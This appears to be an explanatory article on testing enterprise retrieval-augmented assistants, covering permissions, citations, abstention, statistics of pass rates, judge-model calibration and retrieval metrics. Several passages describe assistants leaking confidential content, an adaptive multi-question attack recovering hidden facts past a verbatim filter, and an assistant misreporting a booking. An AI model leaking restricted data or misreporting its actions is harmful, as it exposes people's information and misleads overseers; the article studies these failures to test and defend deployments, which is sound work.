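# Testing language-model deployments: retrieval, permissions, citations, abstention, safe failure and audit records

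## What a deployment consists of and what makes a property testable

Companies and public bodies increasingly use language models, programs that generate text, to answer staff questions about internal documents such as rules or records of past projects. Some of these assistants also carry out small tasks in the organisation's systems. A *deployment* is the model together with everything it runs with in one organisation: the documents, access rules, tools, prompts (standing instructions) and logs. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) starts from the same distinction, since benchmark scores usually describe a model, while the decision to launch concerns a configured system. A model with an excellent score can still be deployed with a tool that moves money and an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality.

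Organisations that deploy an assistant promise that it finds the right source, respects access rights, cites what it used, declines to answer when it lacks the information, fails without harm and leaves a usable record. A tester can turn each promise into a statement that a test could refute, but first has to know what happens inside the deployment and where to observe it.

As an example, an invented company has a staff assistant that draws on 20,000 internal documents. The company has three roles (employee, manager and HR) with different reading rights, and the assistant can file leave requests.

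### One request, from login to log

An employee types, "How many days of carer's leave can I take, and can you book Thursday and Friday?" The employee has already signed in, so the login system attaches an identity and a role to the request. Every later permission decision depends on them. A tester can record which identity arrived with the request and send the same question from three test accounts, one for each role.

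Many deployments rewrite the question into search terms before searching. Recording both the question and the search terms helps testers tell whether a poor result came from the rewrite or the search.

Retrieval is the step that searches the document collection and picks passages for the model. Usually, software splits the documents into passages in advance and converts each one into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. It converts the query in the same way and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Giving a model retrieved text before it answers is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, after a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. A tester can observe the ranked list of passages and which version of which document each came from.

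The deployment then compares the passages with the access-control list, the record of which users or groups may read each document. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) describes a system that retrieved 15 candidates, used a second model to reorder them and keep 10, and then applied role-based rules to remove whatever the user could not read. If the staff assistant worked this way and three of the ten passages came from HR case files, the employee's question would go forward with the other seven. A tester needs the list from both before and after the check, because a clean list afterwards may mean that the check works or only that the search found nothing forbidden. Rules can act at other points too. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) applies them when documents enter the index, at retrieval, and on the server before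 a tool runs.

The remaining passages go into the *context*, the text the model receives before it answers. If a tester could keep only one record, it should probably be the exact text of the context. When an answer is wrong, an earlier step is at fault if the right passage is missing from the context, and the tester has reason to suspect the model if the passage is there. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of legal research tools, notes that any step of a RAG system can introduce an error. It also scores an answer's correctness separately from its groundedness, which means roughly whether the sources support the answer.

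Some deployments keep no such record. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) says that in RAG nothing records which fragments a run could have retrieved. It proposes that the model instead explore an access-filtered copy of the company's files, as a person would browse a shared drive. This criticism seems to apply to logging more than to RAG. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026), each response has a log with the retrieved text, its origin and the evidence that reached the model.

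During generation the model turns the context into text. A tester can record the output, the model version and the settings, but not why the model relied on one passage rather than another. For the booking, the output includes a *tool call*, a structured instruction that ordinary software outside the model carries out. It contains a leave type, two dates and a staff number. A tester should check the leave system afterwards, because the assistant may report a booking that never happened, or make two. Filters may also edit the raw output, so the answer on the employee's screen can differ from it. The last part is the log, which a tester can compare with records that the assistant does not write, such as the leave system's own entries.

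Not every deployment has all these steps. *AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) treats access control, guardrails (automatic filters on inputs and outputs) and monitoring as additions that an organisation can make later, one at a time, to a basic system. So a tester's first job is to find out which steps the deployment has.

### Why a policy or a certificate is not evidence of behaviour

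In January 2026, a bug came to light in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that reads a user's work emails and files. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the assistant was summarising messages labelled "confidential" in the Sent and Draft folders, although customers had policies to exclude them. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the labels and data-loss rules were active at the time. Microsoft replied that users saw only information they were already authorised to see, and that its access controls and policies had "remained intact". The reports and Microsoft's reply can both be true. An auditor who read only the configuration would have found nothing wrong. A test question about a confidential draft could have exposed the fault, but a test that covered only the inbox would have missed it.

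Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a configuration can show what an agent (a model that acts through tools) could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. The same limit applies to automated compliance checkers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) finds blind spots in existing checkers, some of which assess a system from its technical documentation alone.

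A vendor's attestation is even less direct evidence of how a system behaves. Corporate buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor gives an opinion on a company's security controls. In March 2026 the trade press reported that anonymous former customers had accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating such reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they said that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. Delve denied generating reports, according to Development Corporate. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

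Attestations are insufficient even if the accusations are false. An honest SOC 2 report doesn't show whether the staff assistant will reveal an HR file to an employee, because the auditor examined the vendor's controls and did not test this assistant with this index.

Independent certification could narrow the gap. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that developers cannot earn trust by vouching for themselves, and asks certifiers to examine deployed systems and their continuing performance. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US accountants' body AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk. How useful any such certificate is to a buyer will depend on how closely the tested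 configuration matches the buyer's own.

### Governance requirements as tests

*Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) proposed that, instead of relying on document review, an organisation should express each governance requirement as a dataset and an evaluation to run on it, and repeat the evaluation throughout the product's life. Its example of two fictitious firms illustrates the argument but does not test it. Both firms want a system to treat demographic groups fairly. Naïve Corporation inspects the system's design, finds that it takes no sensitive attribute as input, and approves it. The system discriminates anyway, because users' location correlates with the omitted attributes. Governed Corporation tests the system's behaviour. It defines fairness as statistically equivalent error rates across groups, builds test data divided by group, and measures the rates.

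The proposal runs into a difficulty that McGregor and Hostetler call the data paradox. An organisation needs realistic data to test a system before launch, but those data come from using the system after launch. They recommend starting with the closest substitute, restricting what the system may do, and widening its scope as real cases come in. For the staff assistant, old help-desk tickets would be a reasonable start. McGregor and Hostetler would also keep the test data away from the people who build the system, since developers can tune a system to its test just by comparing scores between versions.

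NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute, covers similar ground. It has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's *Measure*, the guidance on the third function, asks organisations to define acceptable limits for performance, document their test sets and metrics, test in conditions similar to deployment, and show that the system can fail safely beyond its knowledge limits. It recommends red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately attack the system, to find mismatches between claimed and actual performance. It also asks for a written account of the risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure.

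The guidance sets no numerical limits and supplies no test cases. That is reasonable for a document meant to fit every kind of AI system, but it leaves most of the work to the reader. NIST is now revising version 1.0, after a White House plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A newer NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more practical and gives a four-stage method for building customised tests; comments on it closed on 6 October. There is no established testing practice to copy yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

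### A five-part form

An *observable property* is a statement about a deployment's behaviour that a recorded test can show to be false. "Our agent is safe" does not qualify, and Zhao rejects it before examining any records. Zhao proposes fixing four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Adding NIST's acceptable limits suggests a five-part form for such statements.

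The *claim* describes one behaviour of one configured system. Srivastava's example is a server-side check that rejects refunds over a limit, whatever the model writes.

The *population* is the set of cases that the claim covers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong without a defined population. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report miles driven and disengagements (moments when the automated driving stops and a person takes over). Each company chose its own vehicles and routes, so comparing their disengagement rates mixes the quality of the systems with the difficulty of the driving. Raw counts are worse because they leave out the total number of cases. Twelve complaints a month about the staff assistant would be 4% of 300 questions or 0.04% of 30,000.

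The *measurement* specifies what to count, where on the request path to count it, and who or what grades the results. The *threshold* is the value at which the statement fails, and the company should choose it before the first run. McGregor and Hostetler warn that teams who choose thresholds late anchor them to what the system can already achieve.

The *evidence kept* is whatever another person needs to check the verdict, including the versions of the model, the index and the rules. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release check for RAG systems that saves a snapshot of the test data and the thresholds with every run. The check distinguishes between observed, declared, inferred and missing evidence. Missing evidence can lead to manual review or a verdict of "not evaluable", but never to a pass. This rule matters because if the log lost 40 of 600 contexts,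 an average over the other 560 would show no sign of the loss.

### "Accurate and secure" in six statements

Suppose the company's policy says "The assistant is accurate and secure." To test it, the company writes 600 questions, each tied to a role. For 480, the answer is in documents the asker may read. For 60, the forbidden questions, it is only in documents the asker may not read, and for the last 60 it is in no document. The group depends on the role, so a question about a managers-only memo is among the 480 when a manager asks it and among the forbidden 60 when an employee does. The company also gives each question an expected outcome. For the 480, this is the right document and a reference answer, and for the other 120 it is an *abstention*, a response that declines to answer. Zeloni and colleagues also let a test case list phrases that must not appear, which suits the forbidden questions.

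The groups need separate scores because an assistant that answered all 480 correctly and never declined would get 80% overall while failing all 120 that it should have declined.

| Property | Claim | Population | Measurement | Threshold | Evidence kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | The context includes a passage that answers the question | The 480 answerable questions | Compare the context with the document on record for each question | At least 456 of 480 (95%) | Ranked list, context, index version |
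| Permissions | The context includes no text that the asker may not read | All 600 questions, each sent under its role | Compare every passage in the context with the access-control list | 0 violations in 600 | Passage lists from before and after the check, version of the access rules |
| Citations | The cited source states what the sentence citing it says | Every citation in the answers to the 480 | A grader reads each sentence beside its source | At least 95% of citations | Answer, cited passage, grade |
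| Abstention | The assistant declines if no document open to the asker has the answer, and otherwise answers | The 120 questions it should decline and the 480 it should answer | Count abstentions in each group | Declines at least 114 of 120 and answers at least 432 of 480 | Question, context, answer, grade |
| Safe failure | With the permission service down, the assistant reveals no document text and files no leave request | Scripted questions and leave requests, sent while the service is off | Read the answers and the leave system's entries | 0 violations | Time of the fault, answers, leave system's entries |
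| Audit records | The log shows who asked, what the assistant retrieved, which rules ran and what it answered or did | All 600 questions and the scripted leave requests | Check each log entry for these items and match bookings with the leave system | Every request | Log extract, leave system's entries |

This company chose these thresholds, and another might defend different ones. A missed passage wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but nobody can undo the disclosure once an employee has read an HR file, so the company requires 95% for finding passages and allows zero permission violations. Zero violations in 600 tries does not prove that the true rate is zero, because a sample of that size can miss rare violations. The company also has to decide whether one failed row should stop a release.

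The six statements are narrower than the policy sentence. Zhao's rewrite of a firm's boast that "a person approves every external email" is also narrower than the original, covering only emails with attachments that one agent sent in March under version 3 of one policy. None of the staff assistant's six statements covers whether the documents themselves are right, so an assistant that finds an out-of-date leave policy, cites it properly and repeats it word for word could pass all six. On NIST's advice, the company should record that omission next to the table.

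## How many test cases are needed and who grades them

Each of the six statements sets a threshold, such as 456 passes out of 480. The usefulness of such a count depends on which 480 questions the company asked, how much the result could have varied by chance, and whether the graders could recognise a wrong answer.

### Where the questions come from

A *test set* is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with an expected outcome for each. Its natural source is the log of what people have already asked. A random sample of the log would consist mostly of the most common types of question. Suppose 60% of the questions to the staff assistant concern leave and pay, 30% concern IT and travel, and 10% concern contracts and grievances. A random sample of 480 would include only about 48 of the last type, where a wrong answer probably does the most damage. The tester can instead sort the log by type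 and draw 160 questions at random from each.

That sample no longer matches real use, so the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 156 of the leave questions, 152 of the IT questions and 128 of the contract questions. The total is 436 of 480, or 90.8%. Weighting each type by its share of real traffic gives 95.0%. If the company's threshold is 95%, the assistant fails on the unweighted total and just passes on the weighted one. The company should choose the method before the run. The 80% success rate on contract questions may matter more than either total.

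Logs have their own biases. Staff stop asking about subjects the assistant handled badly, and people who never trusted it leave no questions. Labelling adds a less obvious bias. If the tester uses the assistant's own search to find the right document for each question, questions that the search cannot handle tend to drop out of the test.

Experts can write the cases that logs lack. Few employees type in a request for a colleague's disciplinary file, so somebody has to invent most of the 60 forbidden questions. But experts often write with the document open and borrow its wording, which makes the right passage easier to find than when an employee types "time off for my mum". They also pick hard cases on purpose, so the pass rate on their questions doesn't estimate everyday performance. The company should report that rate separately. NIST recommends using domain experts, and internal experts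 who were not front-line developers of the system.

Following McGregor and Hostetler, the company should hide at least part of the test set from its developers. A hidden set gives a more accurate score, but its expected answers can become outdated, for instance if the leave policy changes in April. The developers are the people most likely to notice, but they can't see the set, so someone outside their team has to maintain it. For the staff assistant, the simplest arrangement is to hide all 600 questions and give developers a separate practice set.

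### How precise a pass rate is

The true pass rate is the rate over all the questions of that kind that staff might ask, and a sample only estimates it. If testers drew many samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of questions in the sample.

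This formula works badly for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%, which is where most deployment tests sit. If every question passes, the interval has no width at all, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the textbook "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

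(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The Wilson formula pulls the interval towards 0.5 and keeps it between 0 and 1. For a rate of 0.88 on 30 cases, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives a textbook interval of 0.763 to 0.996 and a Wilson interval of 0.719 to 0.955.

For 456 passes out of 480, the Wilson interval runs from 92.7% to 96.6%, so an assistant that just meets the threshold may have a true pass rate below 95%. If the company wants the whole interval at or above 95%, it needs 466 passes. Either rule is defensible, but only the stricter one supports a claim that the true pass rate is at least 95%.

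Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about one leave policy are not independent, because the assistant will probably fail most of them if its search cannot find that policy. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, ran many trials that shared a prompt and a game. Resampling whole groups of related trials instead of single trials widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. The staff assistant's tester could limit the problem by writing only one or two questions per document.

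### When nothing fails

For permissions, the company requires zero violations. If the true failure rate is f, the chance that n independent questions all pass is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 300 the bound is about 1%, and with n = 60 it is about 4.9%.

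| Questions | Wilson interval if 95% pass | Upper bound on the failure rate if none fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 86.3% to 98.3% | 4.9% |
| 120 | 89.5% to 97.7% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 91.9% to 96.9% | 1.0% |
| 600 | 93.0% to 96.5% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% to 95.7% | 0.1% |

The first row, not the 600 row, gives the bound on the staff assistant's failure rate for forbidden questions, because only 60 of the test questions ask for something the user may not read. On the rest, the search is less likely to retrieve a forbidden document. If employees asked 1,000 forbidden questions a year, as many as 49 violations would be compatible with a perfect test score. To lower the bound to 1%, the company would have to write another 240 forbidden questions.

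The bound also assumes that the test questions are similar to a random sample of the questions people will ask. It doesn't hold when an employee keeps rewording a request until the system reveals something it shouldn't.

### Comparing two versions and repeating runs

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists comparing error bars by eye among common practices that do not show whether a change made a real difference. Suppose a developer changes the search settings, and the assistant now finds the right passage for 452 of the 480 questions instead of 436. The Wilson intervals are 87.9% to 93.1% for the old version and 91.7% to 95.9% for the new one. A manager who sees that they overlap might conclude that the change made no real difference.

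Both versions ran on the same questions, so a better method is to compare them question by question. McNemar's test looks only at the questions on which the versions differ. Say the new version finds 24 passages that the old one missed, and misses 8 that the old one found. If the versions were equally good, each of those 32 questions would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would then occur only about 0.7% of the time, which is good evidence of a real improvement, though someone should still read the 8 new misses. When the versions differ on five questions or fewer, no split can reach the usual 5% significance level, so small test sets often can't show which of two good versions is better.

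Running each question only once also misses variation between runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the assistant may book leave correctly today and fail at the same request tomorrow. If it succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, an employee who books leave eight times a year has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8) of seeing at least one failure.

Two assistants can have the same 90% average pass rate on a test set but differ in reliability. If nine tasks in ten always pass and the tenth always fails, 90% of tasks pass eight times in a row. If every task passes 90% of the time, only 43% do. The first assistant has a short list of broken tasks to fix, while the second is unreliable on every task. Testers can tell them apart by running each task several times and reporting the share of tasks that pass every time. They should not count eight runs of 60 questions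 as 480 cases, since the repeats add no new questions.

Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotypes in model outputs, had a model classify 200 responses twice at temperature zero, and 7 classifications changed.

### Exact match, experts and judge models

Exact match compares an output with the expected one, usually after standardising case and punctuation. It costs little to run, gives consistent results and suits answers with one correct form, such as a document number or an entry in the leave system. It works badly for prose, where "five days" and "one working week" can both be right. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested defences meant to stop RAG systems from leaking their documents, and compared an exact-answer grader with human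 raters. The grader flagged only 51.8% of the responses in which the raters saw source content, and missing leaks in this way makes a leaky system look safe.

Experts can recognise a correct paraphrase, but they are slow and disagree with each other. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research-integrity rules, three people labelled 1,000 responses, and each pair agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of them. The company could have two HR specialists grade the same sample independently and a third settle any differences. If the two often disagree about one question, its reference answer probably needs rewriting.

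A *judge model* is a language model that grades another system's answers. It usually receives the question, the answer, some marking instructions and sometimes a reference answer. Many teams rely on judges because they are fast enough to grade every test run. Raw agreement with people, the usual argument for relying on a judge, is weak evidence. If 95% of the assistant's answers are right, a judge that approves everything will agree with the experts 95% of the time without detecting a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), which is 0 for the judge that approves everything and 1 for a perfect judge.

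*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where experts had picked the better of two responses, raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only between 0.38 and 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the paper puts chance agreement at about one third, and at that rate 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.775. Part of the gap may arise because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.875. A judge's score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well it will grade questions about leave.

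Consistency is also a poor guide to a judge's quality. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran it again, yet it favoured the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. This bias matters most when a judge compares two versions side by side, and showing each pair in both orders exposes it. Norman and colleagues also found that a preference for longer answers, which earlier studies had found to be substantial, was close to zero in all 21 judges.

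Judges can do very well on a suitable task. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, gave its judges a detailed marking scheme and compared their grades with a security expert's on 60 checkpoints. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.94, and the judges were slightly stricter than the expert.

The worst result comes from a live product. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering agent for food and drink brands that had a built-in judge and an automated gate for blocking faulty versions. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about the shopping cart or the order confirmation, but its marking form covered only intent, brand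 voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. The gate did not use the judge's scores and reacted only to crashes, missing responses and a few fixed checks.

A zero-failure bound calculated from that gate's results would have been meaningless. The staff assistant's tester can guard against this by planting some answers known to be wrong and checking that each one appears as a failure in the final report.

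### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge makes two kinds of error, so two numbers describe it. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. People grade a sample of answers, the calibration set, to estimate both. The judge's observed pass rate combines the right answers it accepts with the wrong answers it lets through:

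observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge accepts 432 of the staff assistant's 480 answers, a rate of 0.90. The judge accepts 95% of right answers (a sensitivity of 0.95) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (a specificity of 0.80). The corrected share of right answers is (0.90 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70/0.75 = 0.933, or 448 of the 480. The judge accepted about 426 of those 448 and about 6 of the 32 wrong answers.

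Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that an imperfect judge's raw score is too low for good systems and too high for bad ones. With the error rates above, the change comes at a true rate of 80%, and an assistant that was right half the time would score 57.5%.

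The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. If they came from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the interval formula in Lee and colleagues gives roughly 87% to 100% for the staff assistant. A Wilson interval on the raw score, which ignores the judge's errors, would be 87% to 92%. Most of the extra width comes from the uncertain sensitivity, so their method would assign roughly 160 of the 200 human grades to right answers and 40 to wrong ones.

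The company may not need the judge at all. If people graded 200 randomly chosen answers and found 187 right, the Wilson interval would be 89% to 96%, which is narrower than the corrected judge's interval and needs no correction. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they evaluated beat human grading alone for a given number of human grades, though a judge did on an easier benchmark. A judge is most useful when it is very accurate or when the company wants to grade many more runs than people could.

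Grading many runs means reusing one calibration of the judge, which is risky because a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on multiple-choice biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 when it graded the first model and 0.38 when it graded the second; a judge no better than guessing would score 0. In one comparison that applied a single calibration to both models, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A new version of the staff assistant that writes in a different style could also change the judge's error rates, so each version needs at least a small human-graded sample of its own. Published corrections often assume constant error rates. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated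 a judge's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 pairs of review comments and used them to correct its labels on 65,704 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction also fails when the judge reports no defects, because there is then nothing to scale up.

Comparing systems by a model judge's scores requires a statistical correction, even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". Arawjo also advises keeping the human grades used to tune a judge's instructions separate from those used to validate it, for the same reason that developers should not see the test set.

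### What 118 papers measured as "protection"

Published research often neglects these precautions. *Protection Is Not One Event* mainly surveys 118 papers that propose ways to protect RAG systems. Two of its 32 annotators coded each paper independently, and a third person settled any disagreement. Before that step, kappa for the main category was 0.867. This may be a little high, because the released data count a pair of annotators as agreeing whenever the disagreement log has no entry for them.

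Of the 118 papers, 108 (92%) report that their method improved protection, 9 report mixed effects and 1 reports a worse result. The annotators' ratings of the test methods make that success rate hard to believe. They rated 72 papers (61%) as high concern because these gave single figures without intervals, repeated runs or statistical tests. They rated only one paper as low concern for independence, because nearly all the authors tested their own defence against attacks they had set up themselves. Only 11 papers let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the replies, while 51 allowed only one. Journals' and authors' preference for positive results may have raised the 92% further.

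Liu and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is that papers used the word "protection" for different measurements. Some papers counted passages that the system copied word for word. Others counted leaked names and phone numbers, documents that an attacker could reconstruct from the index, or restricted documents that the search returned. Another group tested whether the owner of a document collection could later prove that someone had used it, which does not prevent leaks. The largest group, 47 papers, mainly tested whether planted text could corrupt the answers or whether the system could trace an answer to its source. Only 21 papers mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or an attacker.

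In their experiment, two of these measures gave very different results. A filter that removed any eight-word sequence matching a protected source cut long verbatim copying to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt to the replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. After a single question the figure was 3.3%, so a one-question test would have missed nearly all of the leakage. If a vendor says a product "protects" HR files, the staff assistant's owners should ask what the vendor counted as a leak and how many questions the attacker could ask.

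## Whether the system finds the right documents

The company wants the context to include a passage with the answer for at least 456 of its 480 answerable questions. When the search misses that passage, the model can only decline, guess or rely on what it learned in training. The search has several steps, which tend to fail in different ways.

### From 20,000 documents to a few passages

*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method of splitting documents into passages, which follows paragraph breaks and aims for 200 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) per passage. The usual error is to separate a rule from its exception. If one passage ends with "Employees may take ten days of carer's leave" and the next begins "after a year's service", the search may return only the first. To reduce this risk, Zendel and colleagues also fetch the passages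 before and after each of the top five results. This helped slightly in their tests, but they used 15 topics, and one or two could account for the gain.

Indexing stores the passages so that software can search them quickly, but entries can be missing or out of date. If the staff assistant's index held only 19,500 of the company's 20,000 documents, no search setting would find the other 500, so the tester should first compare the list of indexed documents with the company's full list. Document counts can differ even for a public collection used in research. *CMASS* (2026) reports 553 million documents in ClimbMix, a collection of web text, and Zendel and colleagues report about 563 million, though the gap may only reflect different ways of counting.

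Keyword search ranks passages by the query words they contain. BM25, the standard formula, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for length. Keyword search fails when the question and the document use different words, such as "time off for my mum" and "carer's leave". Vector search, which compares embeddings, can match those phrases. Its usual error is to return text that is close in meaning but wrong in detail, such as the parental-leave policy or last year's carer's-leave policy. Company files make this error more likely because many of them are similar. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, measured how similar documents were to their ten nearest neighbours, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.83 in files from Onyx, the software company behind the benchmark, and 0.69 in a collection of web pages.

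Many systems run both keyword and vector search and merge the lists. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears in. A passage that comes tenth in both lists scores 2/70, or 0.029, while one that comes first in keyword search but is missing from the vector results scores 1/61, or 0.016. Merging can therefore rank a passage low when only one method can find it, for example because it contains an exact form number.

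A reranker, a slower model that compares the candidates with the question, may then reorder the merged list. It cannot recover a passage that the earlier search missed, and it sometimes moves good passages down. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) added a reranker, and two judge models rated the new top ten results better while a third rated them worse.

Finally, the system keeps the first k passages. If k is 5 and the right passage is sixth, the model never receives it. A larger k lets in more irrelevant text. A permission filter that runs after the cut-off can leave fewer than k passages.

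### Four ways to score a ranked list

Suppose an employee asks, "What happens to my pay and pension if I take unpaid leave?" Three documents are relevant: the leave policy, the payroll guide and the pension notes. The search returns five documents, with the leave policy at rank 2 and the payroll guide at rank 5. It misses the pension notes.

| Measure | Calculation | Score | Suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
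| Precision@5 | Relevant documents in the top five, divided by five | 2/5 = 0.40 | Systems in which irrelevant text is costly or misleading |
| Recall@5 | Relevant documents in the top five, divided by all relevant documents | 2/3 = 0.67 | Questions that need every relevant document |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document | 1/2 = 0.50 | Questions that one document can answer, when people read from the top |
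| nDCG@5 | Relevant documents weighted by position, divided by the best possible total | 0.48 | Comparing rankings, especially when relevance has grades |

The last measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives a relevant document at rank i a value of 1/log₂(i + 1), so documents lower in the list count for less. Here the total is 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018. An ideal list would put the three relevant documents at ranks 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. The score is the first total divided by the second, which is 0.48.

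The staff assistant's model reads all five passages, so their order probably matters less than whether the right ones are there, and recall is the natural measure. If an employee asks about both leave and the pension, a lenient grader might accept a context that includes only the leave policy, though the employee would learn nothing about the pension. For questions with several parts, the company should require every document recorded as relevant to the question. Precision can also mislead, because if only one document is relevant, precision@10 cannot exceed 0.10, however good the search is.

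Ordinary recall counts documents, although several may repeat the same fact. Coverage measures instead count *nuggets*, the separate pieces of information a complete answer needs. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 text search configurations and found that coverage measures were better than relevance measures such as nDCG at predicting how much of the required information reached the answer. Coverage measures predicted this less well in systems that search repeatedly, because those systems can fill gaps with later queries.

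### Who decides what is relevant

All these scores depend on labels marking which documents are relevant, and nobody can read 20,000 documents for each of 480 questions. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST runs every year to compare search systems, uses pooling. According to NIST's *TREC Lingo*, the pool for a track (one of the conference's competitions) usually consists of the top documents from each entry, and human assessors label those. Scoring usually treats documents outside the pool as irrelevant.

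This assumption can distort the scores a lot. Suppose the document at rank 1 in the example is also relevant, but nobody labelled it. Then four documents are relevant, and three of them are in the top five. True precision is 0.60 instead of 0.40, recall is 0.75 instead of 0.67, reciprocal rank is 1 instead of 0.50, and nDCG is 0.79 instead of 0.48. The assumption can also make scores too high. If the unlabelled relevant document is outside the top five, true recall is 0.50 instead of 0.67.

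Missing labels hurt new search methods most because these methods find documents that no earlier system put in the pool. The organisers of another TREC track ran a separate retrieval task partly to add variety to the pool (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026). The company can similarly pool results from keyword search, vector search and an HR specialist's manual search.

Judge models can also label documents, but they disagree about what counts as relevant. In Irankhah and colleagues' tests, one judge rated 75.9% of the pooled documents as relevant and another only 49.4%. Judges are more reliable for comparing whole systems. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found that a group of judge models ranked the competing systems in much the same order as NIST's assessors. On individual documents, even the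 best automatic labels that teams submitted had an agreement of only 0.34 with the assessors. Errors on single documents can cancel out in an average over many topics, but that doesn't help a tester who needs to know whether the system found the right policy for one question.

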